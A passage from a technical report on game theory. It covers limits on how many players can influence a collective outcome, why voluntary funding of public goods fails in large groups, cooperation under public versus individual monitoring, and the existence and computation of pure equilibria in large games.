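Suppose instead that each member defects by mistake with probability 0.01. One member's behaviour then affects the signal only if no other member defects. The probability that no other member defects is about 0.37 with 101 members and about 0.00004 with 1,001. At most 299 members can be 0.05-pivotal under this rule, far below the general limit.

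The limit on the number of pivotal players stays fixed as the group grows only if the probability of a mistake does too. If that probability shrinks as 1/n, the chance that none of the others slip stays at about 0.37, so everyone has an influence of about 0.37 however large the group is. This is consistent with the theorem, because η is then 1/n and the limit 1/(2ηα²) grows in proportion to n. In practice, a chance of mistakes that looks negligible in a small group may be what makes each person's influence negligible in a large one. Applying the bound to real people requires a good estimate of how often they slip.

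The bounds also assume that the outcome is a single number. When an online marketplace publishes a separate rating for each seller, every seller has a large influence on one part of the outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky handle such cases with channel capacity, a concept from information theory, which here is the most information that the collective signal can carry about the players' individual signals. They show that a squared measure of influence, averaged over the players, is at most the channel capacity divided by n, times a constant that depends on the noise. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most log 2 for any n, so the average squared influence is at most a constant over n, and influence itself is of order 1/√n, as in Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's bound. With a rating for each seller, capacity grows in proportion to n, so the bound need not fall as n grows. This difference between public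 signals matters a great deal for repeated cooperation.

### How much independence the bound needs

If all the voters copy the same weather forecast and the voting rule follows them when they agree, then the expected outcome is 1 given a yes from any one voter and 0 given a no. By the formula for Vᵢ, every voter then has an influence of 1, so a limit on the number of pivotal players requires some independence between the votes.

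The variance proof uses independence only to set E[DᵢDⱼ] to zero. For this, it is enough that the signals are pairwise independent, which means that any two are independent even if three or more together are not. For example, two fair coin flips and a third signal that indicates whether they match are pairwise independent, although any two of the three determine the other.

Gradwohl and colleagues were the first to prove a bound under this weaker condition. They let outcomes range from −1 to 1 and count a player as pivotal if, with probability more than p, learning that player's signal moves the forecast by more than α. They show that fewer than 8/(pα²) players can be pivotal. The variance argument lowers this bound to 1/(pα²), because each pivotal player contributes more than pα² to the variance, and the variance of an outcome between −1 and 1 is at most 1. Becker presents his result as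 strengthening theirs, but Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's bound is still sharper when signals are fully independent.

Gradwohl and colleagues describe the quantity they bound as the variation a player can cause, but they define it as the change in the expected outcome when one learns the player's signal. The two are equal when signals are fully independent, but they can differ under the weaker condition of pairwise independence, because learning one signal may tell us something about how the others are related, and changing it may break that relationship.

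One of their constructions shows how much the two can differ. Seven players each receive a signal of 0 or 1, and only eight combinations of signals ever occur, all equally likely. Each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any two signals are independent, and any two of the eight combinations differ in exactly four places. So if one player flips a signal, the result is not one of the eight combinations, and the player who made the change can be identified. A rule can then give 1 for the eight combinations and whenever one player has changed a 0 to a 1, but 0 whenever one player has changed a 1 to a 0.

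The outcome is always 1 when all players report their true signals, so learning one player's signal does not help predict it. Every player's influence is therefore zero under the definition based on learning. But a player who always reports 0 lowers the expected outcome to 1/2, while one who always reports 1 keeps it at 1. Each of the seven players can therefore change the expected outcome by 1/2. If the signals were fully independent fair coins, at most six players could have an influence above 0.4. The same construction works with 15 players, 31 players, or any larger number one less than a power of two, so there is no limit on how many players can matter in this sense.

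Pairwise independence is thus enough to limit how many signals are informative about the outcome, but not to limit how many players can change the outcome by their own choice. The assumption of full independence should stay for the second limit.

### Influence beforehand and the deciding vote

A player's influence is calculated before the others' signals are known, and it can differ sharply from the chance that the player ends up deciding the result. Suppose the town builds the bridge if the number of yes votes is odd, and each resident votes by tossing a fair coin. Whichever way one resident votes, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so every resident has zero influence. Yet once all the votes are in, changing any one of them would reverse the decision.

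Individually, the signals contribute nothing to the variance of 1/4, which comes entirely from how they combine. Influence can also be small when the coins are not perfectly fair. If each resident says yes with probability 0.4, influence under this rule is 0.2 raised to the power n − 1, which is 0.04 with three residents and about one in ten million with eleven.

The example shows a limit on what a bound on pivotal players can guarantee. If every resident wants the bridge, it is an equilibrium for each to vote by tossing a coin, because neither vote is better than the other beforehand. Half the time the town does not build, and every resident then regrets their vote, because changing it alone would have gained them the full value of the bridge. This happens even though the number of pivotal players is zero. Low influence limits what players expect to gain by changing their actions before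 the result is known, but only low sensitivity, which this game lacks, makes payoffs predictable.

Computer scientists mostly study the probability of casting the deciding vote. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) defines the influence of one input to a yes-or-no rule as the probability that the result is still undetermined after fair coin flips set all the other inputs. Gradwohl and colleagues also call this quantity "influence" and call Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's quantity the "effect", as do Häggström, Kalai and Mossel in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (2004). This report uses "influence" only in Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's sense and calls the other quantity the probability of being decisive.

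Under the odd-or-even rule everyone is decisive with probability 1, so there is no upper limit on the number of players who are likely to be decisive. The limit applies again if the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra yes can never turn a yes result into a no. Switching a vote from no to yes can then change the outcome only from 0 to 1, so a player's influence equals the probability of being decisive when the signals are independent. Most voting rules in use are monotone, so it is easy to treat the two quantities as one.

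Kahn and colleagues asked how small the largest probability of being decisive can be. The question makes sense only for rules that are reasonably balanced between yes and no, because a rule that outputs yes only if every input is yes gives each input a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, as *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) points out. For a balanced rule, it was already known that the average probability is at least 1/n. Kahn and colleagues proved that at least one input has a probability of at least a constant times (log n)/n. This bound is the best possible apart from the constant, because Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial had already constructed a balanced rule in which every input's probability is of that order.

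With a million players and fair-coin signals, the average influence under a balanced monotone rule is at most 0.001, and majority rule comes close with 0.0008. A designer who wants individuals to matter as little as possible can instead use a rule like Ben-Or and Linial's, which lowers every player's influence to the order of 0.00001. No balanced rule can lower everyone's influence much further.

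The lower limit, unlike the upper one, fails completely under pairwise independence. Gradwohl and colleagues take the kind of list used in the seven-player example, add its mirror image, with every 0 and 1 exchanged, and let a fair coin decide which list the signals come from. The outcome is 0 for the original list and 1 for the mirror image, so each occurs half the time. Each player's signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either list, so it doesn't help predict the outcome. If the group is large enough, they can choose the outcomes for all other signal combinations so that the rule is monotone and no player is ever pivotal, because changing one signal in a combination from either list never changes the outcome.

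## Public goods and repeated cooperation when few players are pivotal

People who can barely change a collective outcome have little reason to give up money or effort for it. A limit on individual influence therefore limits how much money a group can raise from willing contributors, and how many people will keep cooperating when others can see only the group's overall result.

### Paying for a bridge

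A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, such as a bridge without a toll. Suppose a town of n residents is considering a bridge that costs 0.4n, or 0.4 per resident. Each resident values the bridge at 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and only that resident knows which. In a town of 10,000, about 5,000 residents value the bridge at 1, and it is worth its cost if at least 4,000 do. The probability that fewer than 4,000 do is below one in 10⁸⁰.

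The town can use any procedure, such as a vote, a round of pledges or a bargaining session, as long as nobody expects to lose by taking part and the payments cover the cost on average. Let Q₁ be the probability that the town builds the bridge when a given resident behaves like someone who values it, and let T₁ be that resident's expected payment. Let Q₀ and T₀ be the same quantities when the resident behaves like someone who doesn't value it.

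Residents who value the bridge at 0 get nothing from it, so they take part only if T₀ is at most 0. Residents who value it at 1 can always behave as if they didn't, so they must not gain by it:

Q₁ − T₁ ≥ Q₀ − T₀.

Together these give T₁ ≤ Q₁ − Q₀. The right-hand side is the resident's influence on whether the town builds, so someone who values the bridge pays no more than their influence. With fair-coin signals, average influence is at most 1/√n, so the influences of all residents add up to at most √n. Each resident values the bridge with probability one half, so the expected revenue is at most √n/2. If the town builds with probability P, its expected cost is 0.4nP, and therefore

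P ≤ (√n/2)/(0.4n) = 1.25/√n.

For 10,000 people this is 1.25%, although the bridge is almost certain to be worth building.

The true figure is far lower. Half of a resident's influence equals the probability that the town builds the bridge and the resident values it, minus the probability that the town builds it and the resident doesn't value it. Adding this up over all residents shows that revenue depends on how far those who value the bridge outnumber the rest when the town builds. To cover a cost of 0.4n, they must outnumber the rest by 0.4n on average in those cases, so on average 70% of the town must value the bridge. The best voluntary scheme therefore builds only when an unusually large majority wants the bridge, and such majorities become extremely rare as the town grows.

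| Residents | Probability that the bridge is worth its cost | Limit from 1.25/√n | Best that any voluntary scheme can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 40% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 12.5% | 0.0065% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.25% | less than one in 10³⁰⁰ |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved the general result for a group that must decide yes or no unanimously, when each member's gain or loss from a yes is private. Under mild conditions, if the members' values are independent, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. This is a counterexample to a common reading of the "Coase theorem", that people who are free to bargain will reach an efficient outcome.

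### What the town could do differently

*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden 1997) lists the assumptions behind this result, which Rafael Rob also reached in 1989. Values are private and independent, contributions are voluntary, the budget balances, and nobody can keep non-payers off the bridge. Changing any of these assumptions can change the conclusion. If everyone's value were publicly known, for example, the town could raise the 4,000 it needs by charging 0.8 to each of the roughly 5,000 residents who want the bridge.

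If the town can tax, residents can't opt out of paying. Suppose the town builds the bridge if at least 40% of residents vote yes, and then charges everyone 0.4. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy, because an extra yes can only make the bridge more likely, and residents want that exactly when the bridge is worth more than 0.4 to them. The town then builds whenever the bridge is worth its cost. But about 5,000 people pay 0.4 for a bridge that is worth less than that to them, and we can't tell from the theorem whether a town should be allowed to make them pay.

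Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, study a model with two kinds of people who differ in how they weigh the good against money. They show that if the planner cares only about the total benefit, not who pays, the best scheme is simply a vote followed by a lottery that picks who pays. In the bridge example, the lottery would pick 4,000 residents to pay 1 each.

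The model also explains why voluntary schemes fail. In a large population, one resident's report barely changes the probability that the town builds the bridge, so any scheme in which people report honestly has to charge both kinds of resident nearly the same amount. Those who value the bridge least will stay out unless it is worth that amount to them. If they valued it at 0.5 instead of 0, the town could charge everyone 0.4 and nobody would object.

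According to Dearden's account of Mailath and Postlewaite's results, a town can also drop the balanced budget, but in a very large town the sponsor must then cover the cost minus the sum of the lowest values residents might have. In the bridge example, that is the full 4,000. If the town instead requires only majority approval, the outvoted minority must bear the same amount.

A toll booth works much better here. If the town charges 0.9 to cross, the 5,000 or so residents who value the bridge will pay, and the revenue of about 4,500 covers the cost. Each resident still has almost no influence on whether the bridge exists, but can now use it only by paying. The toll causes no waste in this example because the people it keeps off would get nothing from crossing. If residents' values varied more, the toll would also exclude some who would have benefited a little. However, Dearden shows that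 when a project has a fixed total cost, an auction-like scheme with exclusion comes close to full efficiency as the number of people grows.

### Projects whose cost grows slowly

The bridge costs 0.4 a head regardless of the town's size. A voluntary scheme can raise only an amount of order √n, so it can pay for projects whose total cost grows more slowly than that. If the bridge cost 10 in total, a town of 10,000 could build it about 95% of the time. The town would build it whenever at least about 4,916 residents said they valued it, and would charge each of them about 0.002. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, credit Martin Hellwig (2003) with showing that voluntary provision can succeed in large groups when the cost per head falls.

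Battaglini and Palfrey study projects that need volunteers instead of money. A project succeeds if at least m of the n members take part, and each member's cost of taking part is private. Some members have costs close to zero. When about m people are expected to take part, one volunteer is decisive with probability of order 1/√m, so people volunteer only if their cost is below about that fraction of the benefit. About n/√m people have costs that low, which is enough to reach m only if m is at most of order n^(2/3). They prove that the probability of success goes to one if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and to zero if it grows faster.

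An organisation that can only make requests can ask who is willing, pick exactly m volunteers at random if there are enough, and otherwise ask nobody to contribute. This is close to the best such an organisation can do. The probability of success still tends to zero when m grows faster than n^(2/3), but it falls much more slowly than without an organisation, and Battaglini and Palfrey find that this can help groups of several thousand. For groups the size of a country, they conclude that somebody must have the power to compel people.

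Their limit is stricter than Mailath and Postlewaite's because members can refuse after the organisation has picked them. Suppose an event needs three of ten people and is worth 0.5 to each. If the organisation picks three at random, even a member with the highest possible cost of 1 has an expected cost of only 0.3, so everyone is willing to enter the draw. But anyone with a cost above 0.5 will refuse if picked.

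### Cooperation when only the total is visible

People who deal with each other repeatedly can make their later behaviour depend on earlier results, so someone might cooperate today to avoid losing the benefits of cooperation later. Game theorists call this a repeated game. They measure the players' patience with a discount factor δ, where a payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now.

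Suppose n people fish in a lake. Keeping to a quota lowers a fisher's payoff by 0.2 in the current period. The only public news is whether the lake is healthy, which depends on everyone's catch. Fishers who try to keep to the quota exceed it by accident one time in ten, and fishers who ignore it stay within it by accident one time in ten. These accidents are independent. Payoffs in each period lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9.

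A fisher's future payoffs are worth at most 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 today. If trying to keep to the quota changes the probability of good news by a, it can add at most 9a to this value, which covers the cost of 0.2 only if a is at least 1/45. Trying raises the probability of actually keeping to the quota from 0.1 to 0.9, so a is 0.8 times the influence of the actual catch. That influence must therefore be at least 1/36.

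The variance argument now limits how many fishers can meet this condition. The news is yes or no, so its variance is at most 1/4. Each fisher who keeps to the quota accounts for at least 0.1 × 0.9 × (1/36)² of it, so their number is at most

0.25 × 36² / 0.09 = 3,600.

This limit does not depend on the number of people on the lake. If a million people fish there, at least 996,400 of them have no reason to keep to the quota. They behave myopically, choosing whatever is best for them in the current period. The limit holds in every period, whatever the news has been so far.

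Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) established results of this kind for games in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and an anonymous aggregate outcome. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2001), in *Large nonanonymous repeated games*, used the bounds on pivotal players to extend these results to outcomes that depend on who did what. So a rule for the lake that counted some fishers more than others would not help. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, reaches a similar conclusion for many small players who face one large one.

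In all of these results the players' patience stays fixed while the group grows. More patient players have more to lose, so larger groups can cooperate. In the lake calculation, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit from 3,600 to about 436,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that patience helps less than this suggests. Patient players can judge each other over long stretches of time, but any single period's behaviour is then less likely to decide the verdict. By their bound, everyone on the lake can keep to the quota in every period only if there are at most about 220,000 people when δ is 0.99. (At δ = 0.9 their bound allows about 20,000, so the simpler calculation is stricter there.)

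### Punishing everyone

The limit of 3,600 allows for bad news that hurts some players and benefits others. In practice, punishments often hurt everybody, as when a cartel responds to a fall in the market price with a price war. Sugaya and Wolitzky take up David Hume's remark that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. Each of the two neighbours knows that shirking means "the abandoning of the whole project".

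Collective punishment works badly in large groups because accidents also set it off. Suppose bad news occurs with probability P even when everyone on the lake keeps to the quota, and that everyone then loses future payoffs worth L. These accidental punishments lower the value of cooperating, which limits how much the players can lose. Even if full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 in every period, L can be at most 9/(1 + 9P), compared with 9 if there were no accidents. To deter a fisher from ignoring the quota, the probability of bad news must therefore rise by at least 0.022 + 0.2P when he does so.

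With 144 fishers this is just possible. If 18 or more violations trigger punishment, accidents cause it about 19% of the time, and one fisher who ignores the quota raises that probability by 6.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.1 needed. With 160 fishers, no cut-off works, so collective punishment can sustain cooperation among only about 150 people on this lake. A higher cut-off makes accidental punishment rarer but also makes one person's behaviour less likely to be decisive. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in general, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if the players' patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the size of the group.

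### Watching individuals

The limits disappear if players can see what each person does. Suppose an inspector checks a random 3% of fishers each period and can tell whether each one kept to the quota. Anyone who fails loses future payoffs worth 8.5, for example by losing their licence to a newcomer. Ignoring the quota makes a fisher 0.8 more likely to fail if inspected, so it raises the chance of this loss by 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 per period. The expected loss is 0.204, which exceeds the 0.2 gained by ignoring the quota. Honest fishers lose their licence by accident in only 0.3% of periods. These figures don't depend on n, so the scheme works as well for a million fishers as for a hundred.

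The public information grows in proportion to the group, as it does when an online marketplace rates each seller separately. The inspector publishes about 30 results for a lake shared by 1,000 people and 30,000 for a lake shared by a million. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random audits of this kind can sustain nearly any mutually beneficial arrangement if players are patient enough relative to the amount of information per person, and that no other kind of monitoring could do much better. The audits work because each player's rewards depend only on signals about that player, so one person's unlucky result doesn't affect anyone else's incentives.

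Measuring the total in more detail does not have the same effect. A market price can take many values, but if it contains noise that doesn't shrink as the market grows, it still carries only a bounded amount of information.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers as an example of a large group that cooperates. It has more than 7,000 members, accounts for over 90% of Canadian production, and monitors each member's sales. Producers who break the rules face searches, fines and the loss of their syrup, and can eventually lose their farms. Elinor Ostrom's case studies of farmers, fishers and herders who share a resource also describe close monitoring and penalties for individual violators. These cases fit the theory, but because the groups succeeded, they do not show how often large groups fail without such monitoring.

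Individual monitoring may not be enough if some people never cooperate, whatever the incentives. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show that voluntary contributions to a public good then break down in large populations, even if the group can reward each contributor individually. As with the bridge, the group can still succeed if it has the power to compel people, in this case by fining those who don't contribute.

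### People who care about others

All these calculations assume that people care only about their own payoffs. A small influence on a decision that affects many people can matter a great deal to someone who cares about them. Suppose the 10,000 residents decide on the bridge by majority vote. One vote is decisive with probability 0.008, and when the town is evenly split the bridge is worth 1,000 more than it costs. Voting yes therefore brings the town an expected gain of 8. Someone who weights other people's gains at one twentieth of their own would value that at 0.4, fifty times what a purely selfish resident would pay for the same influence.

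Large groups may therefore still pay for public goods voluntarily, but the theorems show that self-interest alone cannot explain it when nobody can exclude non-payers. Battaglini and Palfrey note that models of voluntary behaviour have difficulty explaining how many people take part in collective action unless they assume that people enjoy taking part or feel a duty to.

The results also allow for a few players who matter a lot. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller and many buyers. The seller is tempted to supply poor quality, while each buyer is content to buy as long as quality is high. One public signal about the seller is enough to sustain good quality however many buyers there are, because only the seller needs an incentive to resist temptation.

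There is little experimental evidence on how group size affects cooperation under public monitoring. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 2013 laboratory study by Camera, Casari and Bigoni that included a public monitoring condition and found less cooperation in larger groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no test of their prediction that individual penalties work much better than collective ones in large groups, even when little information is available.

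## Pure equilibria in large games: existence, computation and mediators

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but players may have to randomise. Azrieli and Shmaya note that many theorists are reluctant to treat rational decisions as coin tosses. In a pure equilibrium every player takes a definite action, so nobody regrets their choice after seeing what the others did. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always rather have shown the other side. But a game with many players and a low enough Lipschitz constant λ always has a pure ε-equilibrium.

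### Why a pure equilibrium exists

If λ is extremely low, the proof is short. Starting from any combination of actions, every player switches at once to a best response to it. The others' switches change the payoff from each of a player's actions by at most (n − 1)λ. The player's chosen action may lose that much and an alternative may gain that much, so switching again gains the player at most 2(n − 1)λ. This is below ε whenever λ is at most ε/(2n), which is 0.000005 for 10,000 players and ε = 0.1.

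The going-out game with 10,000 players has a λ of 0.0001, which is twenty times too high, and the method fails badly. With h = 0.4 and everyone at home, each player's best response is to go out. All 10,000 then go out and get 0, though each would have got 0.4 by staying home.

Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem allows much larger λ. If each player has at most m actions, a pure ε-equilibrium exists whenever λ is at most ε/√(8n ln(2nm)). With m fixed and n growing, λ only has to be small compared with 1/√(n log n). Their proof uses the probabilistic method, which proves that something exists by showing that a random draw produces it with positive probability.

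Each player independently draws one action from their mixture in a mixed Nash equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. Before the draw, every action in a player's mixture maximizes that player's expected payoff. The drawn actions can therefore fail to form an approximate equilibrium only if some payoff after the draw is far from its expected value.

McDiarmid's inequality, named after Colin McDiarmid, limits how often that happens. Let F be a quantity that depends on N independent draws, and suppose that changing any one draw moves F by at most λ. Then for any r greater than 0,

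Pr(|F − E[F]| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2r²/(Nλ²)).

If F is an average of N quantities between 0 and 1, then λ = 1/N and the bound is Hoeffding's inequality. The proof is also similar. We reveal the draws one at a time and update the forecast of F after each. Given the earlier draws, the possible new forecasts at each step lie within an interval of length λ, so by Hoeffding's lemma that step's factor is at most exp(t²λ²/8). Multiplying the N factors and choosing the best t gives the result. The exponent is four times that of the general bound that Azrieli and Shmaya use.

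Now fix a player i and an action a, and let F be the payoff that i would get from a against the actions the others draw. With r = ε/2 and N = n − 1, the probability that F misses its expected value by ε/2 or more is at most 2·exp(−ε²/(2(n − 1)λ²)). There are at most nm pairs of a player and an action. The probability that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, and this sum is below 1 if

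λ ≤ ε/√(2n ln(2nm)).

So with positive probability there is no miss. In such a draw, a player's payoff from any other action is at most ε/2 above its expected value. That expected value is no higher than the drawn action's, and the drawn action's payoff is at most ε/2 below its expected value. The player therefore gains at most ε by switching, so the drawn actions form a pure ε-equilibrium.

For n = 10,000, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is 10.6 and the limit on λ is about 0.00022. The constant in Azrieli and Shmaya's version gives half that, about 0.00011. Increasing the number of actions per player from two to 100 lowers the first limit only slightly, to 0.00019, because the number of actions enters through the logarithm.

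When λ is at the limit, the proof shows only that at least one draw from the mixed equilibrium is a pure ε-equilibrium. Halving λ multiplies the exponent by four, which brings the probability that a draw fails below one in 10¹³. Almost every play of the mixed equilibrium is then a pure ε-equilibrium, a property called hindsight stability.

### How close the theorem is to the limit

Azrieli and Shmaya also construct games with a λ of 60/√n, payoffs between −1 and 1, and no pure 1/3-equilibrium. The games can be pictured as a square grid of lights with a switch for each row and each column, where a switch reverses every light in its line. Half the players each control a row and want its lights on, while the other half each control a column and want its lights off. A player's payoff depends on the number of lights in their line that are as they want minus the number that are not, up to a cap.

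For some starting patterns, however the row players set their switches, more than a third of the columns have such a lopsided mix of lights that their owners can reach the cap by choosing the right setting. If the column players respond nearly as well as they can, they come out well ahead in total. Each light that pleases a column player displeases a row player, so at least one row player must be well behind, and that player can reverse the deficit by flipping the switch. Therefore, no setting of the switches satisfies every player.

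The theorem and these examples differ by a factor of √(log n) in how λ shrinks with n, which is why Azrieli and Shmaya call the theorem almost tight. The constants differ by much more. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the examples have a λ of 30/√n and no pure 1/6-equilibrium. For 10,000 players, λ is 0.3 in the examples, whereas the theorem guarantees a pure 1/6-equilibrium only when λ is at most 0.00036. Whether one always exists for values of λ in between is unsettled for this many players.

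The number of actions matters when it is very large. Azrieli and Shmaya give each player a separate coin for every opponent in the other half of the group. An action sets heads or tails for each of these n/2 coins, so each player has 2^(n/2) actions. These games have a λ of only 1/n but no pure 1/8-equilibrium. This is consistent with the theorem, because ln(2nm) is then proportional to n and the limit on λ shrinks to order 1/n.

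In anonymous games, a pure ε-equilibrium exists whenever λ is at most ε/(2m), however many players there are. The proof first lets players split themselves between actions, such as 60% out and 40% at home, and finds an equilibrium of that game. The Shapley–Folkman theorem, a result about sums of sets, then lets us assign a single action to each of all but m − 1 players without changing the totals. Rounding the remaining m − 1 players changes any payoff by at most mλ.

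| Games covered | Limit on λ | 10,000 players | 1,000,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games, by one round of best responses | ε/(2n) | 0.000005 | 0.00000005 |
| All games, by random draw | ε/√(2n ln(2nm)) | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous games | ε/(2m) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The table uses two actions and ε = 0.1. The restaurant game, where λ = 0.01, shows how different the last two rows are. When people play its coin-tossing equilibrium, the outcome usually leaves many of them with large regrets, but the game also has pure equilibria. In one, nobody eats out, since a lone diner would get nothing. In another, just enough people eat out for the restaurant to be worth about as much as dinner at home.

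### Finding a pure equilibrium

Azrieli and Shmaya's proof starts from a mixed equilibrium but gives no method for finding one. A game with 10,000 players and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of actions, far too many to list. Computer scientists therefore ask how many payoff queries an algorithm needs to find an equilibrium, where a query specifies one combination of actions and returns every player's payoff. Checking a proposed pure equilibrium in a game with n players and m actions takes at most nm queries, which is only 20,000 here.

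Finding one can be much harder. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* shows that, for λ in the range where Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem applies and ε below some constant, any randomised algorithm that works for all two-action games needs at least

λ²·2^(cnλ/ε)

queries, for some constant c greater than 0. The proof builds on an idea of Azrieli and Shmaya. Take any small game and replace each player with a group of L copies, each of whom plays against the average behaviour of the other groups. One copy makes up 1/L of a group, so the new game has a λ of at most 1/L. In a pure equilibrium of the new game, the share of each group that takes each action gives a mixed equilibrium of the old one. For example, if 1,000 people on each side play matching pennies, it is a pure equilibrium for 500 on each side to show heads, and this corresponds to the fair coin toss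 in the two-player game. An algorithm that finds pure equilibria in large games could therefore find mixed equilibria in arbitrary games, and Yakov Babichenko had already proved that this takes exponentially many queries.

The bound is about growth, so it matters only for very large groups. At the highest λ it covers, with ε = 0.1 and supposing that c were 1, it would require about 10¹⁷ queries for a million players but only two or three for 100,000. If λ is of order 1/n, as in the going-out game, the exponent stops growing with n and the bound gives no information. For two-action games with a λ of 1/n, there is even a randomised algorithm that finds a mixed equilibrium with ε slightly above 1/8 using a number of queries that grows only with log n. (Tossing fair coins, which takes no queries, guarantees ε = 1/2.)

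When a game has a short description, the number of queries an algorithm needs doesn't determine how hard it is to find an equilibrium. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each other player, so about n²m² numbers describe the whole game. An algorithm can learn all of them and still face a hard calculation. Goldberg and Katzman (2022), in *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, proved that finding a pure ε-equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete for some constant ε when λ is of order n^(−α), for any fixed α between 2/3 and 1. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to this one: given one end of a line in a graph too large to write out, find another end, which must exist. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and no known algorithm solves one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no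 faster than some fixed power of the input size.

The hard part is finding the mixed equilibrium. Given a sufficiently accurate one, Goldberg and Katzman turn it into a pure equilibrium without any random draws. They fix the players' actions one at a time, choosing each to limit the growth of a running sum of the squared payoff gaps between the two actions, over the players who have been close to indifferent. At the end few players can have a large regret, and those few switch actions together. This method needs a lower λ than the random draw does, about 0.00005 instead of 0.0002 for 10,000 players with two actions and ε = 0.1.

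### Anonymous games are easier

An anonymous game with n players and two actions has only n + 1 possible totals, so an algorithm can try each of them. Suppose it tests whether an ε-equilibrium can have exactly 6,000 of 10,000 people going out. For each person, it checks whether going out is within ε of the best choice when 5,999 others are out, and whether staying home is within ε of the best choice when 6,000 others are out. The total works if everyone has at least one choice that passes, going out passes for at least 6,000 people, and it is the only choice that passes for at most 6,000. Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem for anonymous games guarantees that some total works if λ is at most ε/4. With more actions, assigning people to actions is a network flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Goldberg and Katzman credit this method to Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou.

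Players may also reach an equilibrium by themselves. In the going-out game with h = 0.4, suppose everyone starts at home and decides in turn, seeing how many are already out. The first 6,000 go out, the other 4,000 stay home, and then nobody wants to change. If everyone decides at once instead, all 10,000 go out, then all go home, and they keep alternating indefinitely. For anonymous games with two actions and low sensitivity, Babichenko found a randomised polynomial-time procedure that uses only players' best responses. Nobody has found such a natural procedure for Lipschitz games in general.

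Anonymity helps less if payoffs can jump and the required accuracy is very high. In *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, Liu (2026) studies mixed equilibria of anonymous games without any limit on λ. For a fixed number of actions, earlier algorithms run in polynomial time when ε = n^(−c) for any fixed c < 1. Liu shows that with three actions and ε = 1/n, the time needed grows roughly like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial. With two actions, the problem is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small.

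This is because expected payoffs based on totals can still depend on how each individual plays, not just on the expected total. Suppose two opponents either each choose action A with probability 1/2, or one always chooses it and the other never does. The expected number choosing A is 1 in both cases, but a payoff of 1 received only when both choose A averages 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second. This hardly matters for most purposes, since ε = 1/n is a tolerance of 0.0001 in a town of 10,000.

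Liu's result for ε = 1/n depends on ETH-for-PPAD, the assumption that the end-of-line problem takes nearly exponential time. The assumption is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about logic problems. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that conjecture in 2026, but they are only slightly faster than exponential, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. ETH-for-PPAD allows for speedups of that size, so the refutation does not contradict it, though it gives some reason to trust such assumptions less. The PPAD-completeness results do not depend on ETH-for-PPAD.

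### Coordinating through a mediator

Even when a pure equilibrium is easy to calculate, the players still have to coordinate on it. Any 6,000 of the 10,000 residents can go out, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. If people also differ in how much they like their homes, nobody has the information to do the calculation. A mediator can help by collecting reports of players' types and suggesting an action to each. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2014) studies mediators that, much like a route-planning app, cannot force anyone to take part or to follow a suggestion.

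A mediator could calculate an equilibrium for the reported types and tell each player their part, but a single report may change which equilibrium it calculates. Suppose 1,001 people choose between a cinema and a park. Each gets 0.8 times the share of the others who choose the same place, plus 0.2 for being at their favourite, which only they know. No one can change another's payoff by more than 0.0008. Everyone going to the cinema is an equilibrium, because someone who prefers the park gets 0.8 at the cinema and would get only 0.2 alone in the park. Everyone going to the park is also an equilibrium.

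Suppose a mediator asks everyone which place they prefer, then sends them all to the cinema if an odd number say they prefer it, and to the park otherwise. Its suggestions always form an exact equilibrium. But the mediator has high sensitivity, unlike the game, because any one person's report decides where all 1,001 people go. Someone who knew the other reports would gain 0.2 by lying whenever the truth would send everyone to the place they like less.

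### Privacy as a cap on influence

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 to protect people whose data goes into a calculation, limits exactly this. A procedure with random output satisfies it with parameters ρ and κ if, for every player, every two reports r and r′ that the player could make, every combination of reports from the others, and every set B of possible outputs,

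Pr(output in B, given r) ≤ e^ρ·Pr(output in B, given r′) + κ.

With ρ = 0.05 and κ = 0, no single report can make any result more than about 5% likelier.

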